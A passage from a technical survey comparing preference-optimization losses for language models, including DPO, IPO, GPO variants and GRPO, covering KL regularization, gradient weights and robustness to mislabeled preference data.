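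The expansion also shows that $\beta$ has two effects. Dividing the expansion by $\beta$ leaves $f'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ plus a constant, so $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the preference term. The factor of $\beta$ that was divided out scales the whole gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) criticizes the common view that $\beta$ only controls KL, since lowering $\beta$ also shrinks the updates in proportion. It proposes a loss with the same optimum as DPO's but without this direct effect on update size. The paper also reports DPO runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL from the reference differs several-fold. This can happen because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\rho$, so a loss of 0.554 can come from a margin of 3 with $\beta = 0.1$ or a margin of 30 with $\beta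 = 0.01$.

### Slopes at large margins

Far from zero, the sign of $f'(v)$ determines what training does to a pair. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses slope downwards everywhere, so gradient descent never stops raising the margin. The hinge and the truncated quadratic are flat beyond $v = 1$, so training on a pair stops there. The squared loss slopes upwards beyond $v = 1$, so training brings the margin back down.

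A loss whose downward slope fades still limits how far the policy moves in a fixed number of steps. If $v$ were the only parameter, it would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps on the exponential loss, so each further unit would take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Tang and colleagues count this vanishing gradient as a form of regularization, though a weaker one than a flat or rising tail.

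They illustrate the difference with a bandit problem from the IPO paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The problem has no prompt and only three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains three judgments: $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$. With $\beta = 1$, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses led to a policy that always produces $y_1$. The other three losses kept the policy closer to the reference.

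The squared loss would be zero if every pair had a margin of 1, but this is impossible because the margin between $y_1$ and $y_3$ is the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest with two margins of 2/3 and one of 4/3, which gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.56. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero once the margins between neighbouring responses reach 1, which gives $y_1$ a probability of about 0.67. With the logistic loss, the probability approaches 1 at any $\beta$. A rising tail does not guarantee that the policy stays near its reference, since the squared loss gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.999 when $\beta = 0.1$.

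Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never unanimous, so losses with a fading slope behave reasonably well in practice. When judges disagree, even the logistic loss has its minimum at a finite margin. But most datasets hold only one judgment per pair, which always looks unanimous. In that case, the network itself can hold margins down, because it shares its weights across prompts and so has to fit similar pairs that have opposite labels.

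*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the tail argument to justify a different shape. Its loss is lowest at $v = 1$, like the squared loss, but beyond that point it rises towards a finite limit, so the force on an overshooting margin fades. The paper presents this as protection against unstable gradients on pairs that the policy already separates well. However, the loss barely pulls back a margin that is far beyond the target. This shape cannot be convex, so it lies outside the family that GPO was meant to describe.

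### The same penalty on different samples

The squared penalty has an exact link to the KL divergence. Let $L(y) = \log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the log-ratio, so that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[L(y)]$. Changing the policy changes this average both through $L$ and through the responses that the policy samples. The contribution through $L$ is zero, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi] = 0$ for any distribution whose probabilities sum to 1. This leaves

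$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[L(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Now draw two independent responses from the policy, hold them fixed, and differentiate half the squared margin between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[\nabla\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(L(y_1)-L(y_2)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big)\Big] = 2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

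The cross terms vanish for the same reason as before. Tang and colleagues print the identity without the factor of 2 because their derivation contains a stray factor of one half. The correction changes nothing important, since a constant factor is equivalent to a different $\beta$.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the single-response version, showing that differentiating $\frac{1}{2}L^2$ on the policy's own samples gives exactly the KL gradient on average. Differentiating $L$ itself looks more natural, but its average gradient is zero, so it provides no regularization. In their small test problems, the KL divergence fell with the squared version and rose with the unsquared one. They also warn that applying such a penalty to each token separately captures only part of the gradient, because it ignores a token's effect on the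 text after it. DPO avoids this problem because its margin uses the log-ratio of the whole response.

The KL penalty in RLHF applies a squared penalty to text the policy currently produces, while offline regularization in a direct alignment loss applies the same penalty to text in the dataset. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the squared estimator becomes biased as soon as the samples come from an older copy of the policy. A fixed preference dataset is a more extreme case, because its responses are not resampled as the policy changes.

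The offline penalty can be zero while the KL divergence is close to its maximum. In the earlier three-response example, the reference is uniform and the data leave out $y_3$. A policy that gives $y_3$ probability 0.99 and splits the rest evenly has a margin of zero on every pair in the data. Its KL divergence is 1.04, and the maximum is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

Tang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data are less obviously incomplete. The reference is a mixture of three Gaussian humps centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by $c$. The data come from three narrower humps at random positions between −1 and 1. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at $c = 0$, but the penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle in one of these while the KL stays high. Tang and colleagues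 needed at most five random attempts to find such a case.

For example, shifting the policy by 0.8 moves two of its humps onto neighbouring humps of the reference and the third to 1.6, where the reference has almost no density. That third hump raises the KL divergence to about 9.6. But if the data cluster around 0 and 0.8, the log-ratios there are only about −0.3 and 0.3, so the penalty barely changes.

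Training begins at the reference, where the two quantities agree much better. If the data come from the reference policy and the drift is small, the KL divergence is approximately half of $\mathbb{E}[\frac{1}{2}\rho^2]$. Only experiments can show how far this agreement extends.

### The summarization experiments

Tang and colleagues first tracked the penalty and the KL divergence while training on a public dataset of human-judged summaries. With a large $\beta$, the penalty stayed low and the KL divergence rose and fell with it. With a small $\beta$, the penalty grew quickly and the KL divergence followed it only loosely. All six losses showed a similar pattern, although the KL divergence varied slightly more with the logistic loss.

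Where the penalty and the KL were well correlated, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. The paper describes the variation in KL as an order of magnitude greater, but both ranges span a factor of 100, and it is the KL values that are ten times larger. The small-drift approximation would make the KL half the penalty, so a KL ten times the penalty suggests that much of the drift happened on responses unlike those in the dataset.

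A second experiment measured summary quality, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the "golden" judge, whose preferences were treated as the truth. Tang and colleagues used it to relabel the whole dataset and trained the policies on its labels. The policies were much smaller T5X models (one appendix gives 110 million parameters, another 700 million). For each loss, the team swept over values of $\beta$ and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The judge compared each checkpoint's summaries with those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online against the same judge.

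As the KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in online RLHF, where it reflects over-optimization, meaning that beyond some point the policy improves on its training objective while the judge rates its output lower. The six losses produced similar curves, with similar peak win rates at similar KL. Different values of $\beta$ produced policies on different parts of the curve. With the logistic loss, the policy easily moved past the peak at $\beta = 0.01$, while at $\beta = 100$ it stayed so close to the reference that it had trouble reaching the peak.

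The squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best near $\beta = 1$, and most of the others near 10. The expansion also predicts a larger $\beta$ for the logistic loss than for the squared loss, but only twice as large. The $\beta$ values named in the paper are all powers of ten, which are too far apart to test that factor. The best $\beta$ for the logistic loss is also uncertain, because a separate breakdown of the same experiment shows its best overall results near $\beta = 1$.

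Comparing KL divergence at a fixed $\beta$ tests regularization strength more directly. The losses were nearly indistinguishable at small $\beta$ but separated into groups at large $\beta$, shown here beside the two predictions.

| | Strong regularization | Intermediate | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by $k$ | Squared, truncated quadratic, exponential | Logistic, Savage | Hinge |
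| Predicted by the tail | Squared, truncated quadratic, hinge | | Logistic, exponential, Savage |
| Measured at large $\beta$ | Squared, truncated quadratic | Hinge | Logistic, exponential, Savage |

The ratio $k$ puts only the squared and truncated quadratic losses in the right group. It places the exponential loss with them, although the exponential allowed about as much drift as the logistic. It also predicts more drift for the hinge than for the logistic and Savage losses, but the hinge allowed less than either. The tail argument places five of the six losses correctly and is off by one group for the hinge.

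The learned rewards probably explain why the policy trained with the hinge loss drifted more than the one trained with the squared loss and less than the one trained with the logistic loss. The hinge loss treats all preferences as equally strong, so a 55% preference moves the policy as far as a 99% one. The squared loss's target for a 55% preference is only 0.10. On clear preferences, the hinge loss stops near the squared loss's target, while the logistic and exponential losses go well beyond it.

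In a final experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM-2, a large language model from Google, compare the results with those of the supervised starting model on 2,000 summaries. All six losses had similar win rates at their best, which came with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and got worse as $\beta$ grew large. The earlier difference in the best $\beta$ between squared and other losses did not reappear. When models trained with different losses were compared directly, all with $\beta = 0.1$, none had a clear advantage. This supports the view that the choice of $\beta$ matters more than the choice of $f$. But the direct comparison used a single, fairly small $\beta$, and the previous experiment had found that the losses differed least in KL at small values.

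### Adding KL back, and later tests

The GPO experiments changed $f$ and kept the data fixed. Another way to test offline regularization is to keep the loss and change the samples the penalty acts on. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Importance of Online Data* with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on fresh, unlabelled responses from the policy. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

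| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Adding the KL term to DPO cut the KL by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and the summaries improved. These results suggest that DPO's built-in penalty does not fully replace the KL term.

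Song and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with DPO or IPO can fit the data well and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy never produces a response $y_3$. Lowering the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same small amount leaves their margin unchanged and frees some probability for $y_3$. Any positive probability there makes the KL infinite. The optimal RLHF policy, by contrast, has a KL of at most $2R/\beta$ when rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL is finite, but DPO's loss sets no comparable limit on it.

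Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, compared the KL gradient with the offline penalty's gradient in a bandit problem with four responses. They trained a policy towards the known KL-regularized optimum for values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they conflict. The similarity was high for large $\beta$, fell quickly as $\beta$ decreased, and could become negative.

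In their set-up, the reference probabilities of the four responses are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. If the policy has one free logit per response, the similarity at the optimal policy works out to about 0.91 for $\beta = 1$, 0.06 for $\beta = 0.2$ and −0.05 for $\beta = 0.05$. At the smallest $\beta$, the policy produces the second response more than 99.9% of the time, so reducing the KL means moving probability from that response back to the first, which is the most likely under the reference. The offline penalty instead pushes both responses down, because both have higher log-ratios than the average response in the data.

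Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the offline penalty lowers the probability of chosen and rejected responses alike and raises that of responses outside the data. Their formula supports a weaker statement. For data from the reference policy, the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L(y)-\bar L)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\bar L$ is the average log-ratio over the data. The weights $L(y) - \bar L$ average to zero, so the penalty evens out the log-ratios without favouring a higher or lower overall level. It does not resist a general fall in the probability of the data, but the cause of such a fall must lie elsewhere.

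Their remedy multiplies the loss on each pair by the policy-to-reference probability ratios of both responses, so that reference samples can stand in for samples from the policy. A cap keeps single pairs from dominating. They tested it on summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With $\beta = 0.01$, the performance of DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then declined as the KL grew. The reweighted DPO leveled off at a KL of about 30, and its performance did not decline. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reached a higher KL than the alternatives and still had the highest win rate, so a smaller KL does not fully explain its advantage. The weights also shrink during training as the stored responses become less probable, which slows learning much like early stopping, so the results are only indirect evidence that the improvement came from a better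 KL estimate.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss shape matters once $\beta$ is well tuned. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) derives a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of a benchmark policy, which depends on how well the data cover the possible responses and on the curvature of the loss. The squared loss has curvature 2 everywhere, while the logistic loss has curvature 0.25 at $v = 0$ and 0.045 at $v = 3$. When curvature is low, a loss slightly above its minimum can mean a large error in the margin. If training ends with a loss 0.01 above the minimum, the scaled margin can be off by 0.1 under the squared loss, but by roughly 0.7 under the logistic loss when the minimum is at $v = 3$. In the paper's summarization experiment, the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss, whereas Tang and colleagues had found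 the two about equal at their best settings.

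## Gradients: the same direction with different weights

The slope of the loss shape does more than keep the policy near its reference: it also sets the size of every update. Gradient descent moves the network's parameters along the negative gradient of the loss. For one preference pair, the chain rule gives

$$-\nabla f(\beta\rho) = -\beta f'(v)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

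The reference model is fixed, so its log-probabilities drop out of the bracket and affect the gradient only through $v$. The bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and it does not contain $f$. For a given pair, the gradients of all pairwise losses built on the log-ratio therefore lie along the same line. The choice of $f$ affects only the gradient weight, $-\beta f'(v)$, and a negative weight reverses the direction.

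### Six weights

The table leaves out the common factor $\beta$. As before, $s = 1/(1+e^{v})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the rejected response beats the chosen one, computed from the policy's implicit reward.

| Loss | $-f'(v)$ | $v=-3$ | $v=0$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $s$ | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Exponential | $e^{-v}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Squared | $2(1-v)$ | 8 | 2 | −4 |
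| Truncated quadratic | $2\max(0,\,1-v)$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 if $v<1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Savage | $2s^2(1-s)$ | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

DPO's logistic weight is the probability $s$. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the largest updates, but no weight exceeds 1. The exponential weight is the odds $s/(1-s)$, which have no upper limit. The squared loss weights a pair in proportion to how far it falls below the target at $v=1$, so the weight is negative above the target, as with the −4 at $v=3$. The truncated quadratic gives the same weights as the squared loss below the target, while the hinge gives every pair below the target the same weight. The Savage weight peaks at about 0.30 near $v=-0.69$ and then shrinks as the policy gets the pair more badly wrong.

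Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies every weight in its row by that constant, which in plain gradient descent is the same as changing the learning rate. Only the ratios within a row distinguish the losses. A pair at $v=-3$ gets 20 times the weight of a pair at zero under the exponential loss, 4 times under the squared loss, 1.9 times under the logistic loss, and about a third of the weight under the Savage loss.

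If the dataset held a single pair and the steps were small, all six losses would take the network through the same sequence of parameters at different speeds, and three of them would stop at $v=1$. A real update adds up the brackets of many pairs, each with its own weight, so its direction can depend on the loss. At first the direction is the same for all six, because every margin starts at zero and every pair gets the same weight. The directions diverge only as the margins spread out. A small $\beta$ keeps the scaled margins near zero for longer, which may be why Tang and colleagues found hardly any difference in KL between the losses at small $\beta$.

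### A mislabeled pair

Preference data contain many wrong labels. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, states that about 20% of annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset labelled carefully by trained annotators. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that collecting more data does not reduce this share.

Suppose the policy has learned from the rest of the data to favour the better of two responses by a scaled margin of 3, but the pair's label is reversed, so it enters the loss with $v=-3$. The other 31 pairs in its batch are correctly labelled, each with $v=0.5$. An even share of the total weight would be 3.1%. The mislabelled pair gets that share under the hinge loss, 7.5% under the logistic loss, 21% under the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and 52% under the exponential loss. Under the Savage loss it gets only 1.5%.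 Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole update when its size exceeds a limit, would leave these shares unchanged.

Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if an example's influence eventually falls as its error grows. The Savage loss has this property, and so does the 2025 method Hölder-DPO. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Hölder-DPO also uses its loss to locate wrong labels.

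The argument has limits. A mislabeled pair reaches $v=-3$ only if the policy learns the right preference from other data. At the start of training, it has the same weight as every other pair, and if the policy later memorizes the wrong label, the margin turns positive and the pair looks well learned. A correctly labeled but difficult pair can also sit at $v=-3$, and the Savage loss gives it little weight too.

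A vanishing weight also does not stop wrong labels from distorting the preference they are about. When many similar pairs share one true preference, the correct and flipped labels push in opposite directions, and training settles where the two pushes balance. For both the logistic and Savage losses, the weight at $v=-3$ is about 20 times the weight at $v=3$, so one flipped label for every 20 correct ones is enough to hold the margin at 3. This is why both losses give the same log-odds in the earlier table of learned rewards. The Savage loss limits the damage to the other pairs in a batch, but it does not correct the noise.

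### Weights that correct for flipped labels

Correcting the noise takes weights that depend on which response the label favours. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) works out how large they must be. Let $q$ be the share of recorded judgments that favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the weights on judgments for and against $y_1$. The weighted DPO loss then has its minimum at a scaled margin of

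$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

If judges really prefer $y_1$ 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of the recorded labels favor $y_1$. Plain DPO then learns a reward difference of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Giving labels for $y_1$ about 3.2 times the weight of labels against it restores the difference to 2.20. The formula also implies that a factor that depends only on the prompt cancels in the ratio, so it changes how fast each pair is learned but does not change the optimum unless the policy cannot fit every pair.

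In practice nobody knows the true share, so methods have to assume or estimate how often labels flip. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) use one flip rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each pair and call their method FA-DPO. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label, allowing for a flip:

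$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big], \qquad p = \sigma(v)$$

They compare the methods by gradient weight. The values below use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and again leave out $\beta$.

| Method | Gradient weight | $v=-3$ | $v=0$ | $v=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| cDPO | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | 0.853 | 0.4 | −0.053 |
| rDPO | $1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 1.078 | 0.625 | 0.172 |
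| FA-DPO | $\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)p}{(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon}(1-p)$ | 0.262 | 0.4 | 0.042 |

The cDPO weight turns negative once $p$ passes 0.9, so margins stop growing at about 2.2. rDPO raises every DPO weight by the same amount, so even mislabeled pairs get more weight than under DPO. If labels flip at random at the assumed rate, the average rDPO update equals the DPO update on clean labels, but individual updates are noisier. FA-DPO is redescending. Its weight falls to zero when a pair's estimated flip rate reaches one half, and above one half the update reverses, in effect correcting the label.

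A logistic regression estimates the flip rates from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up, training alternates between this regression and the policy. To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets according to a randomly initialized logistic model of the same features. FA-DPO had access only to the length features. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the HH_Golden dataset. Accuracy is how often the implicit reward ranks clean test pairs correctly. The win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3 prefers the trained model's responses to those of the supervised starting model.

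| Method | Accuracy, no flips added | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips added | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9% | 58.6% | 87.0% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 99.2% | 60.9% | 88.4% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 96.8% | 56.8% | 77.3% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.7% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO also outperformed DPO with larger models. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. Noise sometimes hurt the generated text much less than it hurt accuracy. For Pythia on UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels reduced DPO's accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to chance, but reduced its win rate only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

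FA-DPO's accuracy barely moved when 40% of labels were wrong because the flips followed a rule of the same mathematical form as its own noise model, so the method could find many of the flipped pairs and reverse them. Purely random flips would have left no rule to find. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* makes the related point that FA-DPO's guarantee holds only if its model of the flip probability is correct. The experiment is better evidence for the value of identifying bad pairs than for any particular loss shape. The uniform corrections protected the win rate on HH_Golden but hardly improved accuracy.

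Other recent methods look for suspicious pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) ranks the training samples and removes or down-weights the highest-ranked ones. *PORT* (2026) proposes reweighting individual tokens rather than filtering out whole pairs, because sometimes only a few tokens in a pair are corrupted.

### Linear-DPO: changing the weight on purpose

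Most losses in this family were designed as formulas, and the gradient weight followed from the formula. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weight instead. Its method is for image generators that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so the standard adaptation of DPO, Diffusion-DPO, replaces log-probabilities with squared prediction errors. Its gradient has the same form as DPO's, with a logistic weight multiplying the difference between the updates for the chosen and rejected images.

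Li and colleagues see two problems with that weight. First, the coefficient that plays the role of $\beta$ is often around 2,500, and like $\beta$ it scales the updates as well as the margin. Second, they argue that the weight shrinks too soon. They say a language model needs no further updates once it clearly separates the two responses, but an image model needs many small updates to refine detail.

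The new weight has no coefficient outside it and replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, cut off at both ends. It is $0.5 - 0.2v$, where $v$ is the scaled margin, limited to the range from 0.01 to 1. The weight is 1 at $v = -3$, 0.5 at $v = 0$ and 0.01 at $v = 3$.

The logistic weights at those points are 0.953, 0.5 and 0.047, so the two curves are close, though the linear weight is smaller at $v=3$. Beyond $v \approx 4.6$ the linear weight is larger again, because its floor exceeds the logistic weight. Such margins need not be rare when the coefficient is in the thousands. Since the new weight never rises with $v$, it is the magnitude of the slope of a convex loss in the GPO family, shaped much like a hinge with a rounded corner. Because of the floor, this loss keeps pushing a pair apart however large the margin becomes, which IPO's squared loss was meant to prevent.

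Linear-DPO also replaces the fixed reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy, so the main results reflect several changes at once. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model, the average HPSv3 score (an automatic estimate of human preference) on one set of prompts was 3.71 before training, 4.38 after Diffusion-DPO and 5.25 after Linear-DPO. For the larger SDXL model, both methods scored 7.16 on the same prompts. In a separate comparison of weight curves, all rescaled to the same range, the straight line did better than the logistic curve and two asymmetric ones, which supports the change of shape by itself, at least for images.

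### A weight times a gradient

The pairwise update is a special case of a more general form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\,\big]$$

DPO gives the chosen response a weight of $\beta\sigma(-v)$ and the rejected response a weight of $-\beta\sigma(-v)$. Supervised fine-tuning gives every example response a weight of 1. Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning weight each response by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the response is than expected.

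*DeepSeekMath* made this comparison in early 2024 and called it a "unified paradigm". It describes each method by its data source, its reward source, and the resulting "gradient coefficient". The table summarizes the paper's entries, leaving out clipping and KL terms.

| Method | Source of responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Starting model | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
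| DPO | Starting model | $\pm\beta\sigma(-v)$ |
| PPO | Current policy | Advantage, estimated with a separate value network |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation |

PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm usually associated with RLHF. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards, so it needs no value network. The table gives the standard DPO weight instead of the one in *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike standard DPO, *DeepSeekMath* averages the log-ratios over tokens. It also prints a different coefficient for each token position, although differentiating its stated objective gives one coefficient for all the tokens of a response.

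Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, split the weight further. They use the identity $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$ to write the update as a product of four parts: a mask that switches off unstable updates, an advantage, the gradient $\nabla\pi$, and a probability in the denominator. They call the denominator a "reference policy", but it is not DPO's $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In supervised fine-tuning it is the current policy, in PPO it is the slightly older policy that produced the samples, and in some methods that learn from stored demonstrations it is 1. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.01, a denominator of 1 makes that token's update a hundred times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning.

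Lv and colleagues conclude that supervised and reinforcement learning updates can share one objective. Their method switches between the two based on how often the model's own attempts at a question succeed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 7 points higher than their strongest baseline on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Their table leaves out DPO, which *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) covers by treating $\pm\beta\sigma(-v)$ as the advantage. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and an online version of DPO that samples its pairs from the current policy. Its derivation holds the sampled pairs fixed while differentiating, although their distribution also depends on the policy.

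*GVPO++* (2026) remarks that the common form follows from the chain rule. Any differentiable loss that depends on the policy only through the log-probabilities of some responses has a gradient of this form, even if the loss is badly designed. The form therefore has no predictive value without restrictions on the weights.

### GRPO and DPO

The claim that GRPO resembles DPO assumes that each response is either correct, with reward 1, or incorrect, with reward 0. If 4 of 16 sampled responses are correct, GRPO gives each correct one a weight of 1.73 and each incorrect one a weight of −0.58. The totals, +6.9 and −6.9, cancel, as DPO's two weights do. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) argues that GRPO owes its success to this contrast between correct and incorrect responses, and that a large group matters much less than people had assumed.

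Their explanation is that subtraction reduces noise in the gradient. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the random variation they share. If the two gradients have equal variance, their difference has lower variance than either one alone when their correlation is above one half. The same reasoning would apply to the bracketed term in DPO's gradient when both responses in a pair come from one model.

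To test the idea, Wu and colleagues reduced the group to two responses. If one is right and the other wrong, the right one gets a weight of +1 and the wrong one −1. Otherwise both weights are zero. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared groups of 2 and 16. The small groups reached 98.1% of the large groups' average performance with an eighth of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. That figure for performance includes what the models could already do before training. Counting only the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, the small groups gained about 94% as much as the large ones.

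The experiment shows that GRPO works with only two responses per prompt, but not that it is equivalent to DPO. With two responses, GRPO's weight stays at 1 however large the margin becomes, so it resembles the hinge loss below its corner more than DPO's logistic loss. Clipping stops GRPO's updates based on how much each response's probability has changed since sampling, not on a margin relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

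Group size also changes how much weight each prompt gets. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the average weight on a correct response is $1-p$ with pairs and $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with very large groups. Relative to a prompt solved half the time, one solved 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times as much weight per correct response in large groups as in pairs. Wu and colleagues leave open whether that emphasis is useful.

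### Differences that the weight does not capture

Two methods with identical weights can still give different results, because the expectation runs over different responses. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on correct answers from the starting model, while its online version trains on correct answers from the current policy. The weight is 1 or 0 in both cases. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed comparably early on, when the policy still resembled the starting model, but the online version was clearly better later. The formula for the weight also doesn't determine which kind of data a method can use. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the basic form of GRPO without requiring fresh samples, despite the method's reputation for needing them.

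Nor do equal and opposite weights mean equal and opposite effects. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step along $g_w - g_l$ changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

The chosen response becomes less probable when the rejected response's gradient is large and points in a similar direction. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The chosen response then changes by −0.6 units and the rejected one by −2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8 while both responses become less probable. No choice of $f$ can prevent this on a single pair, since $f$ only rescales or reverses the step. Preventing it requires weighting the two responses unequally. SLiC-HF and ORPO do this with supervised terms that add weight to the chosen response, and pointwise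 losses do it by setting each weight separately.

Length normalization changes the direction as well. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, the bracket becomes

$$\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)}{|y_l|}$$

With 50 tokens in the chosen response and 30 in the rejected one, the rejected response's gradient counts 1.67 times as much as the chosen one's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines this length normalization with a target margin that grows with the strength of the judge's preference. It also subtracts the target from the scaled margin and divides the result by a learned number $q$ between ½ and 2 for each prompt. Dividing by $q$ affects only the weight. For a pair 3 units short of its target, the weight is 0.95 with $q=1$ and 0.41 with $q=2$, so prompts with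 unreliable comparisons have less influence. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, the paper's Llama-3.1-8B model won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The gain could come from any of the three changes.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Doubling every weight therefore has almost no effect, and much of the difference in scale between the rows of the first table disappears, but variation from pair to pair remains. A few very large weights, which the exponential loss can easily produce, inflate the running average and so shrink the updates for later pairs. Li and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem in image models, where the large coefficient makes DPO's weights so volatile that earlier methods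 resorted to gradient clipping and learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$. Without the outer coefficient, they could reuse the learning rate from supervised fine-tuning.

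## Replacing the KL penalty with other f-divergences

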